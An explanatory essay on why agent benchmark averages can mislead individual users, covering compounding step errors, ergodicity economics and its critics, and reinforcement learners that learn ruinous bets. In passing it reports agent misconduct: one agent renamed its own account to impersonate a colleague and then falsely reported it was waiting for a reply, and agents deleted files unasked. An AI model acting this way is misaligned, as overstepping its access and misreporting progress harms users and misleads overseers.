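# Benchmark averages, compounding errors and what one user of an AI agent experiences over time

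## What an agent benchmark score averages over

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and reading each result before choosing the next action. The model needs a layer of software, called the harness or scaffold, to pass its requests to the tools and return the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

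A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking each attempt, and testers usually publish the result as a single number. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Anthropic's November 2026 model first of 74, with a score of 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index. What a user can infer from such a score depends on how the testers marked the attempts and averaged the results.

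### Steps and runs

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Anthropic's guide calls it a trial, and Chen and colleagues call it an episode. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a failed run in a simulated software company. The task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing copied.

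Those 98 actions are a poor measure of the task's length. The task needed only a handful of steps, where a step is an action that must go right, or be corrected, for the task to succeed. The number of such steps, H, depends on the task, not the agent, and Chen and colleagues define a task's "horizon" in much the same way. A long log is often a sign that the agent ran into trouble. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

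### Marking a run

At the end of a run, a grader judges the result. The grader may be a program, a second language model or a human expert. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state in which the agent left its environment. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database has no reservation. Some graders pass a run only if every check succeeds, while others add up weighted scores and pass it if the total reaches a threshold.

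This choice can change the result more than switching models does. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote to resemble their own work. Each task has about four criteria on average, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight models tested (newer ones have since overtaken it), passed 24.0% of the time, one percentage point ahead of GPT-5.2. In the same runs, it met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task.

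A strict grader may also fail work that some users would accept. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent jobs in simulated web services. After the researchers excluded two suspect families of tasks, there were 219 failed runs on the longest chains. In 169 of them, the agent left the simulated systems in the correct final state and got only its returned answer wrong. A user who needed the records changed and never read the closing message would have been satisfied with those runs. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because 167 of the 169 runs came from two of the simulated settings.

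### From many runs to one number

The same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore repeat each task. Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task, worked out a pass rate for each task, and then took the plain mean of the 480 pass rates. *SkillsBench* (2026) follows the same two stages with three runs on each of 87 tasks. If the agent's chance of success on task i is p_i and the test holds N tasks, the benchmark average is

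p = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N.

p is an expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its chance of occurring. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected value of a run is its probability of success. Vidgen and colleagues define their headline figure as the probability that an agent passes when it runs once on a task picked at random from the benchmark, with every task equally likely.

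This average hides both luck between runs of the same task and differences between tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example from question-and-answer tests for language models. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any given question and the questions differed more in difficulty, so the failures were mostly predictable. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from models getting the same question right on one try and wrong on another.

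The people who built the test also chose to weight every task equally. In *APEX-Agents*, GPT-5 scored 18.3% overall, but 27.3% on the bankers' tasks, 15.3% on the lawyers' and 12.3% on the consultants'. The overall score represents a user who divides their work equally among the three professions. Results differ even more between benchmarks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ten public agent benchmarks, which contain between 45 and 607 tasks each, and finds that the median agent's failure rate ranges from 27.2% to 76.7%.

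NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed items in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy is harder to determine because the test items are only a sample of that population. A user's own tasks may also fall outside that population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use and not in tests before release.

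### The product rule

So far a run has been a single event that succeeds or fails. To see how its steps bear on the result, one needs the idea of independence. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the chance of the other unchanged, as with two tosses of a coin. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. Let r be the per-step reliability, meaning the chance that a step succeeds given that the run is still on track. If a task needs H steps, all must succeed, and each has the same reliability r independently of the others, then

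probability of success = r × r × … × r = r^H.

Under this rule, even a small error rate per step makes long tasks likely to fail. An agent with r = 0.99 completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 500-step task about 0.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. To finish 500 steps with 90% probability, an agent would need a per-step reliability of about 0.9998, or roughly one error in 4,700 steps.

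Reliability engineers have long used this formula for machines. NIST's handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* calls the arrangement a series model and requires that the parts fail independently, at least until the first failure, and that the first failure brings down the whole system. Many machines don't meet the second condition because they have spare parts. In the handbook's example, a space probe's computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission, and adding a second computer on standby raises the figure to 81%. An agent that notices a failed command and tries another has something like a spare, at least where the damage can be undone.

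An agent's steps are also not independent of each other the way coin tosses are. An agent that has understood a system well enough to do its first job there will probably manage the next, while one that has misread its instructions may get everything afterwards wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a baseline that real success rates can exceed or fall below.

Wan and colleagues measured one such departure. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of their jobs when it did each alone. The product rule therefore predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grader checked only the last job in a chain and the earlier jobs that later work depended on, so an agent could skip or botch some of the others without penalty. The researchers attribute the rest of the gap to successes that cluster together. Across all 19 models, success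 still fell from about 93% on single jobs to 74% on the 20-job chains that remained after the suspect families were set aside. Length reduced these agents' success far less than multiplication would suggest, so r^H is best read as a calculation about an idealised agent until someone has checked its assumptions on a real one.

### Four things a user may want to know

Someone who reads that an agent "scores 90%" may have any of these questions in mind:

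- Will my next task succeed?
- Will all of my next k tasks succeed?
- Will this one long task succeed?
- Will the thing I entrust to the agent be worth more in a year?

An agent can average 90% on a benchmark and still do much worse on some kinds of task. Suppose the benchmark has 100 office tasks. The agent succeeds 60% of the time on each of 20 tasks that involve spreadsheets, and 97.5% of the time on each of the other 80. Its average is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 90%.

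The agent's chance of success on a user's next task is 90% if the user's work has the same mix of tasks as the test. It is 60% for an accountant who works only with spreadsheets and 97.5% for a colleague who never opens one.

If a user hands over ten tasks with the test's mixture, the expected number of successes is nine, whether or not the runs are independent, because expected values add. If the tasks are an independent random draw from that mixture and the runs do not affect one another, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On the same assumption about the runs, the accountant's chance of ten successes is 0.6%, and her colleague's is 78%. Nobody could calculate her figure or her colleague's from the 90% alone, so some testers also report pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed.

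A benchmark average is also hard to apply to long tasks because it doesn't include the number of steps in the test tasks. Leaving the spreadsheets aside, suppose the product rule holds with the same r throughout. If the test tasks need 10 steps each, an agent that passes 90% of them will pass a 100-step task about 35% of the time. If they need 50 steps each, it will pass the 100-step task 81% of the time. This calculation requires knowing H and having some reason to think that r stays the same as tasks get longer. One way to avoid counting steps is to measure length in human working time, as the evaluation group METR does with its "time horizon", the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

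The value a user has after a year depends on the size of gains and losses, which a pass rate leaves out. Suppose the user entrusts the agent with a stake, meaning something of value that carries over from one run to the next, such as a codebase. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and each success makes the codebase 1% more valuable. If a failed run leaves the codebase untouched, the expected change per run is a gain of 0.9%. If a failed run destroys 15% of its value, the same pass rate gives an expected loss of 0.6% per run.

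Benchmarks seldom register such damage. In *APEX-Agents*, agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, although no task had asked them to. The criteria rewarded only the required output, so a run could delete a file and still pass. Testers can also restore a test database before the next run, but as Wang and colleagues write, "a sent message stays sent." Even a favourable expected change may not mean that one person will benefit. The expected change is an average over many parallel users at one moment (an ensemble average), which can differ from how a single user's stake changes over a long sequence of runs (a time average).

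Headline averages may understate the failure that an individual user faces. One possible reason is that errors compound within a task. This requires only a single run with many dependent steps, and it can harm a user who has nothing at stake beyond that task. Another is a gap between ensemble and time averages. This requires a sequence of runs with a stake that carries over from one to the next, though each run might be a single step. An agent that works on a large codebase for a year could be subject to both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

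## Ensemble averages, time averages and the dispute over them

Picture a table with a row for each user of an agent and a column for each run. Every cell holds some quantity, such as the money that the user gained on that run. The ensemble average is the mean down one column, over a very large number of users. The time average is the mean along one row, over a very long sequence of runs. The quantity is ergodic if the two agree. If X_i(t) is the value that user i gets on run t, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, state the condition as

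limit as N → ∞ of [X_1(t) + … + X_N(t)] / N = limit as T → ∞ of [X_i(1) + … + X_i(T)] / T

for every user i and every run t, with probability one. The left-hand side is the expected value of X on run t.

Physicists developed the idea in the nineteenth century to describe gases. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* that the average velocity of all the molecules in a chamber at one moment equals the average velocity of one molecule over a long period. Coin tosses behave the same way. If heads scores one point and tails scores none, the average is one half both across many players and over many tosses by one player. If each player instead tosses once and keeps that score forever, the average across players is still one half, but each player's own average is either zero or one.

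Some quantities in a game may be ergodic while others are not. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, show this for a game in which each gain or loss is added to the player's wealth. Suppose a player wins $50 or loses $40 on each toss of a fair coin, however much she owns. Her gain per toss is ergodic because it averages $5 both across many players and over many tosses. Her total wealth is not ergodic, because its expected value rises with every toss and its time average does not converge to a fixed number.

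Even a fair game can lack ergodicity. *A recipe for irreproducible results* (2017) uses Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of repeatedly winning or losing the same small sum. At any fixed time, the average across paths approaches zero as the number of paths grows, but the average along a single path doesn't converge, however long the path. A lack of ergodicity therefore doesn't mean that the typical user loses money. A user with a stake needs to know how fast that stake will grow, which depends on whether gains and losses add or multiply.

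### A gamble that pays on average and ruins most players

Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, describes a simple gamble in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin, gaining 50% of her current wealth on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected factor per round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of infinitely many players grows by 5% a round.

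If she starts with $100, two rounds leave her with $225, $90, $90 or $36, each equally likely. The mean is $110.25, which matches 5% growth per round, but three of the four outcomes are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds. This is equivalent to multiplying her wealth by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round.

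| Rounds played | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

The logarithm enters because it turns multiplication into addition. If f_1, f_2 and so on are the factors in successive rounds, wealth after T rounds is W_T = W_0 × f_1 × f_2 × … × f_T, and so

(1/T) ln(W_T / W_0) = (ln f_1 + ln f_2 + … + ln f_T) / T.

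The right-hand side is an ordinary average of independent terms. By the law of large numbers it settles on the expected value of a single term, which for this coin is

g = ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.053.

This is the growth rate over time, and converting it back gives a factor of e^g ≈ 0.949 per round. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that when gains multiply, the ergodic quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth, just as it is the change in dollars when gains add.

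The logarithm of the expected factor is instead ln 1.05 ≈ +0.049, which is the growth rate of the ensemble average. The two growth rates differ because wealth fluctuates, and a player who loses 40% needs a 67% gain to recover. For modest percentage changes, the growth rate over time is roughly the mean change minus half the variance. If two gambles have the same expected gain, a person's wealth therefore grows more slowly over repeated plays of the more volatile one.

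The mean can rise while most players go broke because a few enormous fortunes outweigh all the losses. After 100 rounds, a player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, and about 14% of players get them. She needs at least 62 to match or beat the average, and only about 1% do. Players with 71 heads or more, fewer than one in 60,000, account for more than half of the expected value. In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009), Peters describes an investor who is bound to lose everything in a scheme that looks attractive only because "a few lucky copies of him in parallel universes" make up for his loss.

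Each round here is a single toss, so none of this ruin comes from errors compounding within a task.

### Averages over a limited number of players

Testers can observe only a finite number of users, and Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, worked out what happens to the average of a finite group. Their model is a continuous version of the coin gamble, in which a quantity undergoes random percentage fluctuations of size σ. Its expected value grows at rate μ, while a single path grows in the long run at μ − σ²/2. In their simulations μ was 0.05 and σ² was 0.2, so the expected value grew by about 5% per unit of time while the typical path shrank by about 5%.

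The average over N independent paths can grow at either rate. At any fixed time, its growth rate approaches μ as N increases. But if N stays fixed and time runs on, the growth rate falls to μ − σ²/2, however large N is. The proof uses the fact that an average can't exceed its largest member. For the average to keep up with the expected value, the luckiest path would need luck that grows in proportion to time. The best luck among a fixed number of paths grows only with the square root of time, so it eventually falls short.

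Peters and Klein simulated groups of 1 to 1,024 paths, with 10,000 repetitions for each size. They recorded when the median group average first differed from the expected value by an amount equal to the starting stake. For a group of N paths, that time closely followed 9.46 + 3.88 ln N. The formula gives about 18 units of time for a group of 10 and about 36 for a group of 1,000, so making the group a hundred times larger only doubles the time. When they lowered the threshold to a tenth of the starting stake, the groups reached it sooner, and the times departed somewhat from the logarithmic pattern. The physicist S. Redner had derived a logarithmic rule in 1990, and Peters and Klein found that groups diverge from the expected value earlier than his argument suggested.

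This affects any test that follows a few users whose gains and losses compound. Over a short sequence, the users' average will probably be close to the expected value and hide the typical user's decline. Over a long one, it will probably fall well below the expected value, unless the group includes a rare winner. The median is steadier because it doesn't depend on whether the group includes one. The problem largely doesn't affect a plain pass rate, since each run counts for at most one success, but it may affect the average value of a codebase or an account.

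### From Bernoulli to Peters

The mathematics is older than the word "ergodic". In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game with an infinite expected payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until heads comes up, and the prize doubles with each toss. Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. He proposed that people weigh the expected change in the usefulness, or utility, of their money, and suggested measuring utility with a logarithm. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything on Peters's coin.

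John Kelly reached the same logarithm in 1956 by asking how a gambler's capital grows. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes whatever share maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this share is one quarter for Peters's coin. She then gains 12.5% or loses 10% in each round, and her wealth grows by about 0.6% per round in the long run, whereas staking everything on the same coin would ruin her.

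The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating this as a rule for everyone. In 1974, he and Robert Merton complained that the law of large numbers had "tempted various writers" to replace a person's actual utility with the logarithm. Given enough rounds, a Kelly bettor will almost surely finish ahead of someone who stakes a different fixed share. But this result leaves out how much either of them wins or loses in the rare remaining cases, which a person may care about a great deal. Under expected utility theory, Kelly's rule is right only for people whose utility is logarithmic.

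Peters attributes the logarithm to the way wealth multiplies rather than to a person's psychology. He argues that the expected value of wealth describes someone who could pool her winnings with copies of herself, which nobody can do. Someone who wants her wealth to grow quickly will seem bold when gains add to it and cautious when they multiply it. "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are," he writes. Peters and Gell-Mann propose defining rational choice as maximising growth over time, though they allow that expected values can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources.

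### The Copenhagen experiments

If Peters is right, the same person should take more or less risk depending on whether gains add or multiply. Meder and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen with 18 volunteers, who each spent two days gambling in a brain scanner. The volunteers began each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They first watched a series of images that changed their balance. On one day each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other each multiplied the balance by a fixed factor. The volunteers then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, without seeing the outcomes. Each gamble gave them an even chance of getting either of two images. At the end of the day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, applied the results to the balance and paid it out in real money.

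The researchers summarised each volunteer's choices with a measure of risk aversion that is 0 for someone indifferent to risk and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. A person who maximises growth should score 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. Every volunteer's score rose, by a mean of 1.001 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17).

The raw choices are less clear-cut. Only 25 of the 312 choices each day clearly separated linear from logarithmic utility. On the multiplicative day, volunteers took the logarithmic option 72% of the time, as predicted. On the additive day they took it 49% of the time, although someone maximising growth should have clearly favoured the linear option. Meder and colleagues conclude only that such behaviour is possible in at least some people under laboratory conditions. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on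 risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, found a similar rise in caution, but only among people answering under time pressure.

### The economists' objections

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, a 2020 reply in *Nature Physics*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang deny that economics rests on the assumption Peters attacks. Expected utility theory can rank probability distributions over outcomes even for one person making one choice. That person doesn't need to repeat the gamble or share anything with parallel copies of herself, and the classic justifications of the theory don't involve averages over time.

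They also offer a counterexample to choosing by growth rate. Someone with $10,000 must pick one of two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves her with less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000, which wipes it out. B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet A has the higher growth rate over time, because that rate averages the logarithms of the multipliers, which gives enormous weight to B's rare disaster.

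A defender of growth rates can object that three rounds are not a long run. Over 10,000 rounds, B's disaster has a 63% chance of happening at least once. But Doctor and colleagues note that they can build a similar example for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and more extreme. The growth rate over time describes what happens eventually, which may take more rounds than anyone will play. They add that people also care about what they can spend along the way, for instance while raising children, which a single growth factor leaves out.

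In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) compares the two theories on a standard problem, how to divide savings between a risky fund and a safe one. Let μ be the risky fund's expected return, r the safe return and σ the risky fund's volatility. Maximising growth means putting a share (μ − r)/σ² of savings into the risky fund. Expected utility theory, in its most common form, gives a share of (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the person's aversion to risk, so the two agree when γ is 1. If the risky fund returns four percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, everyone should put all their savings into it under growth maximisation, while a person with γ = 2 should put in half under expected utility theory.

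Toda mainly objects that Peters's approach has little to offer beyond this case. He argues that it has no worked-out answer for someone who earns, spends and saves over three periods of life, a problem that a competent doctoral student could solve with ordinary economic theory. The objection about scope is fair, but the word "pseudoscience" goes too far, because Toda himself grants that the savings problem yields a testable prediction, and the Copenhagen experiment tested another.

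Doctor and colleagues also had doubts about that experiment. The volunteers received only a final payout, within fixed limits, but the analysis treated each choice as though it were the only one. Percentages are also harder to calculate with than sums of money, and people tend to avoid gambles they can't assess. That alone might have made the volunteers more cautious on the multiplicative day.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, redesigned the experiment with such criticisms in mind. Their co-authors include Peters and Oliver Hulme, who led the Copenhagen group. The team registered its plan in advance and analysed the choices of 58 people, who saw their balance change immediately after each gamble and were paid in proportion to their final balance. All 58 were more risk-averse when gains multiplied. The group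 estimates of risk aversion were 0.10 in the additive game and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, close to the predicted 0 and 1. Personality still mattered, since people who were more cautious in one game tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44).

The new design deals with the hidden balances and the random selection of ten gambles, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about treating choices separately. Skjold and colleagues compare growth maximisation with a version of expected utility theory that applies one fixed utility function to each choice in turn. Doctor and colleagues had argued that expected utility theory concerns the final payout, so a person who plans ahead to that payout may choose differently than this version predicts.

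Both sides accept the arithmetic, and Toda derives the same formula for the growth rate as Peters. They disagree about whether people maximise growth over time, and whether they should. The experiments suggest that people come close to it in some laboratory games. Samuelson's objection to the claim that they should still holds, because a person can know that the typical player loses and still want the gamble for its rare jackpot. Someone deciding whether to entrust a stake to an AI agent doesn't need to take sides. She can use the arithmetic to work out what will probably happen to the stake over a long sequence of runs, then decide how much risk to accept.

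### Programs trained on expected reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers call such a program an agent, but the agents in the experiments below were small neural networks that placed bets, not language models. Agents are usually trained to maximize their expected total reward, so one might learn to take gambles that ruin it.

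The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone permanently wrecks the robot on average once in a hundred trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be wrecked eventually.

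The mistake in this case is to count one trip at a time. The expected total over many trips already accounts for the deliveries that a wrecked robot will never make, and for 23 or more trips it is higher for the safe route. Peters's coin is a harder case, because staking everything maximises expected wealth however many rounds the player looks ahead.

According to the tutorial, the two averages agree in the long run in a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules if the system always settles into the same pattern wherever it starts. They can differ when rewards depend on what the program has already accumulated, when the environment keeps changing, or when the system can end up in one of several sets of states and cannot move between them.

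In their earlier study, Baumann and colleagues trained a program on the coin gamble using proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning method. The program started with 100 points and chose what share to stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, its median final wealth across 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each was 0.00025 points. When the researchers trained it again and rewarded it for the change in the logarithm of its wealth, the median rose to 5,645 points. Exact results varied when they repeated the training, and the second version sometimes learned to stake nothing, but its typical run was consistently better than the first version's.

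A mean taken over a limited number of runs can be misleading. Over 100 runs, the first program averaged 115 points and the second 15,883, so the first seemed to do worse even on expected reward, the measure it was trained on. When the researchers ran the first program a million times, its average rose to about 48,010. The first hundred runs had missed the rare, very high scores that make up most of the mean. Some such scores had occurred during training, and the researchers think this is how the program came to value risky bets.

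In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) tried to correct the problem without changing the reward. Their programs chose between a safe option, which multiplied wealth by 1.2, and a risky one, which doubled it or halved it. The risky option has the higher expected value as long as the chance of halving is below 53%, but it produces faster growth over time only if that chance is below 37%. The researchers trained 40 programs at each setting. Programs that made one decision per training episode switched to the safe option near 53%. When an episode contained several decisions in a row, the switch moved towards 37%.

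A second experiment let programs choose what share of their wealth to invest in a gamble that either tripled the invested money or cut it to a fifth. With even odds, investing everything maximises expected value, while the Kelly criterion gives a share of 37.5%. Programs trained on single rounds learned to invest all or nothing. Those trained with the same choice applied over repeated rounds came close to the Kelly share.

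Repetition did not change the programs' objective, and for any number of rounds the expected final wealth still favours the all-or-nothing policy. Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the shift to the outcomes that came up in training. In long sequences, typical outcomes dominate and huge winnings rarely appear, much as in Peters and Klein's finite groups. If so, the remedy depends on the training sample being small enough to miss the huge winnings, and it could weaken with much more training. *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) avoids this dependence by adding an estimate of growth over time to the training objective, with an adjustable weight between growth and expected reward.

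## When the average and the single user differ

Whether a benchmark average matches one user's experience over time depends on what connects her runs. They may share only the agent, belong to one line of work, or all act on the same stake. Task length also matters, but it does not by itself make her experience differ from the average.

### Independent tasks from the test's own mix

Suppose each user draws her tasks at random from the same mix as the benchmark, and no run affects another. Every run then succeeds with probability p. If S_n is the number of successes in her first n runs, the law of large numbers gives

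S_n / n → p as n → ∞, with probability one.

This holds for every user, so each user's time average equals the benchmark average. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes such agreement as the exception in real-world systems, and a plain success rate under these conditions is one of those exceptions.

Luck still makes users' success rates differ for a while. The standard deviation of a user's success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.9 is 9.5 percentage points after 10 tasks and 3 points after 100. About 7% of users will see three or more failures in their first ten tasks. After a thousand tasks, about 95% of users will have a success rate between 88% and 92%.

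The runs need not be independent. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time in good spells and 45% of the time in bad spells, perhaps because a web service it relies on is overloaded. After each run, a good spell has a 1% chance of ending and a bad spell has a 9% chance. A bad spell lasts about 11 runs on average, long enough for a user to notice. But over the long run, every user spends 10% of her runs in bad spells, so her success rate approaches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The theorem that Baumann and colleagues prove for systems with fixed rules covers this example, because no user can get stuck in either kind of spell.

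### Users who keep to one kind of work

On the office benchmark, an agent succeeds 60% of the time with spreadsheets and 97.5% of the time elsewhere. If one user in five works only with spreadsheets and the others never use them, the average success rate across users on any given day is 90%. Over time, however, each spreadsheet user's own rate converges to 60% and every other user's to 97.5%, so no individual user's rate converges to the average.

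In *Reproducibility and weak ergodicity breaking*, Peters calls a process "strongly non-ergodic" if it stays confined to part of its range. In such a process, a longer record only makes each user's separate figure more precise.

If p_u is the long-run rate of user u, the variance of users' observed success rates after n runs each is

Var(p_u) + E[p_u(1 − p_u)] / n.

In this example the variance is 0.0225 + 0.0675/n. The first term is the lasting difference between users, and the second is luck, which shrinks as n grows. After 100 runs the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, five times what luck alone would produce if every user had a rate of 90%. But after a single run each, the variance is 0.09, the same as it would be with that uniform rate, so a tester with one run per user cannot tell whether failures are spread across all users or keep happening to the same ones.

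An average over different kinds of work can also favour an agent that is nobody's best choice:

| | Spreadsheets | Other tasks | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Agent B | 85% | 85% | 85.0% |
| Agent C | 80% | 93% | 90.4% |

Agent C has the highest average, but the accountant would do better with B and her colleague with A. Baumann and colleagues describe the same problem for their delivery robot, which might work in a small town or in a big city. Training it on the average of the two could produce a policy that suits neither.

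Real agents are uneven in this way. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* warns that an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, or vice versa. A user who knows the pass rate for each kind of task can weight the rates by her workload. For example, someone who spends half her time on spreadsheets can expect agent A to succeed about 79% of the time.

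### One long task

With a long task, the multiplication happens inside a single run. Let X_j be 1 if step j goes right and 0 if it goes wrong. The run succeeds only if every X_j is 1, so its result is the product of all of them. If the steps are independent and each has reliability r, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

E[X_1 × X_2 × … × X_H] = E[X_1] × E[X_2] × … × E[X_H] = r^H.

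The quantity r^H is an ensemble average, the share of many parallel runs that reach the end. It is also the time average for a user who keeps handing over fresh tasks of the same length. If r = 0.99, H = 100 and a thousand users each hand over one task a day, about 37% of them will succeed on any given day, and each will succeed on about 37% of days over the long run.

An end-to-end score on long tasks therefore already includes compounding. If an agent passes 37% of 100-step tasks, a user with a similar 100-step task should expect a 37% chance of success. Lowering that figure to allow for compounding would count the same errors twice. It is a mistake, though, to apply a score from short tasks to long ones. The same agent passes 90% of 10-step tasks, and someone who expects 90% on 100-step tasks will be equally wrong whether they are predicting for one user or a million.

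The growth rate over time is no help here. A failed step multiplies the result by zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so

r ln 1 + (1 − r) ln 0 = −∞

for any r below 1. An agent that errs once in a million steps gets the same growth rate as one that errs at every second step.

A survival curve is more informative than a benchmark average. It plots S(h), the share of runs still on track after h steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. Under the product rule, where each step succeeds with probability r, S(h) = r^h and the hazard rate stays at 1 − r.

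Two agents can have the same benchmark score but very different success rates on longer tasks. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step it reaches. Another misreads its instructions at the first step 63.4% of the time but never errs after that. Both complete 36.6% of 100-step tasks. On 500-step tasks, the first completes 0.7% and the second still completes 36.6%.

### Averaging before and after compounding

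So far every task has had the same per-step reliability. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with r = 0.999, and half are hard, with r = 0.95. The mean per-step reliability is 0.9745, but raising that number to the power H underestimates the average success rate when H is greater than 1.

| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | True average | Estimate from mean r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 77% |
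| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 82% | under 0.01% | 41% | 0.6% |

The estimate is always too low, because the curve r^H bends upwards when H is greater than 1. For any such curve, the average of the powers is at least the power of the average:

(r_1^H + … + r_N^H) / N ≥ [(r_1 + … + r_N) / N]^H.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the two sides are equal only if all tasks have the same r. Easy tasks still succeed at lengths where almost all the hard ones have failed, and a mean reliability cannot represent both.

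Extrapolating from a short test has the same problem. The agent passes 79% of the 10-step tasks. Treating a 100-step task as ten of these in a row gives an estimate of 0.79^10, or about 10%, but the true average is 46%. Such a mixture may explain part of GPT-5.5's result on Wan and colleagues' 20-job chains, where it passed about twice as many as the product rule predicted.

The inequality is favorable only on average. A user whose tasks are all hard completes 0.6% of them at 100 steps, whatever the mean. Longer tasks also widen lasting differences between users. Success rates on easy and hard tasks differ by 5 percentage points at one step, 39 points at ten steps and 90 points at a hundred.

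Mixing tasks also distorts the hazard rate. Across all tasks, the hazard rate is 2.55% at the first step and about 0.13% after 100 steps. It falls because most runs on hard tasks have failed by then and nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones, even though no individual task has become safer. A falling hazard rate in pooled data could therefore mean that agents become steadier as they work, or only that runs on hard tasks failed early.

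### A stake that carries over

A gap of the kind in the coin gamble appears when the result of one run changes what the next run has to work with. Suppose that each run multiplies a user's stake by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.3 with probability 0.1. The expected factor is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02,

so the average stake across many users grows by 2% per run. The growth rate over time is

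g = 0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.035,

which corresponds to a factor of 0.966. The typical user loses about 3.4% per run in the long term, even if each run is a single step.

| Runs | Mean stake | Median stake | Users ahead of where they began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 6 | 1.13 | 1.77 | 53% |
| 7 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 48% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 50 | 2.69 | 0.18 | 25% |

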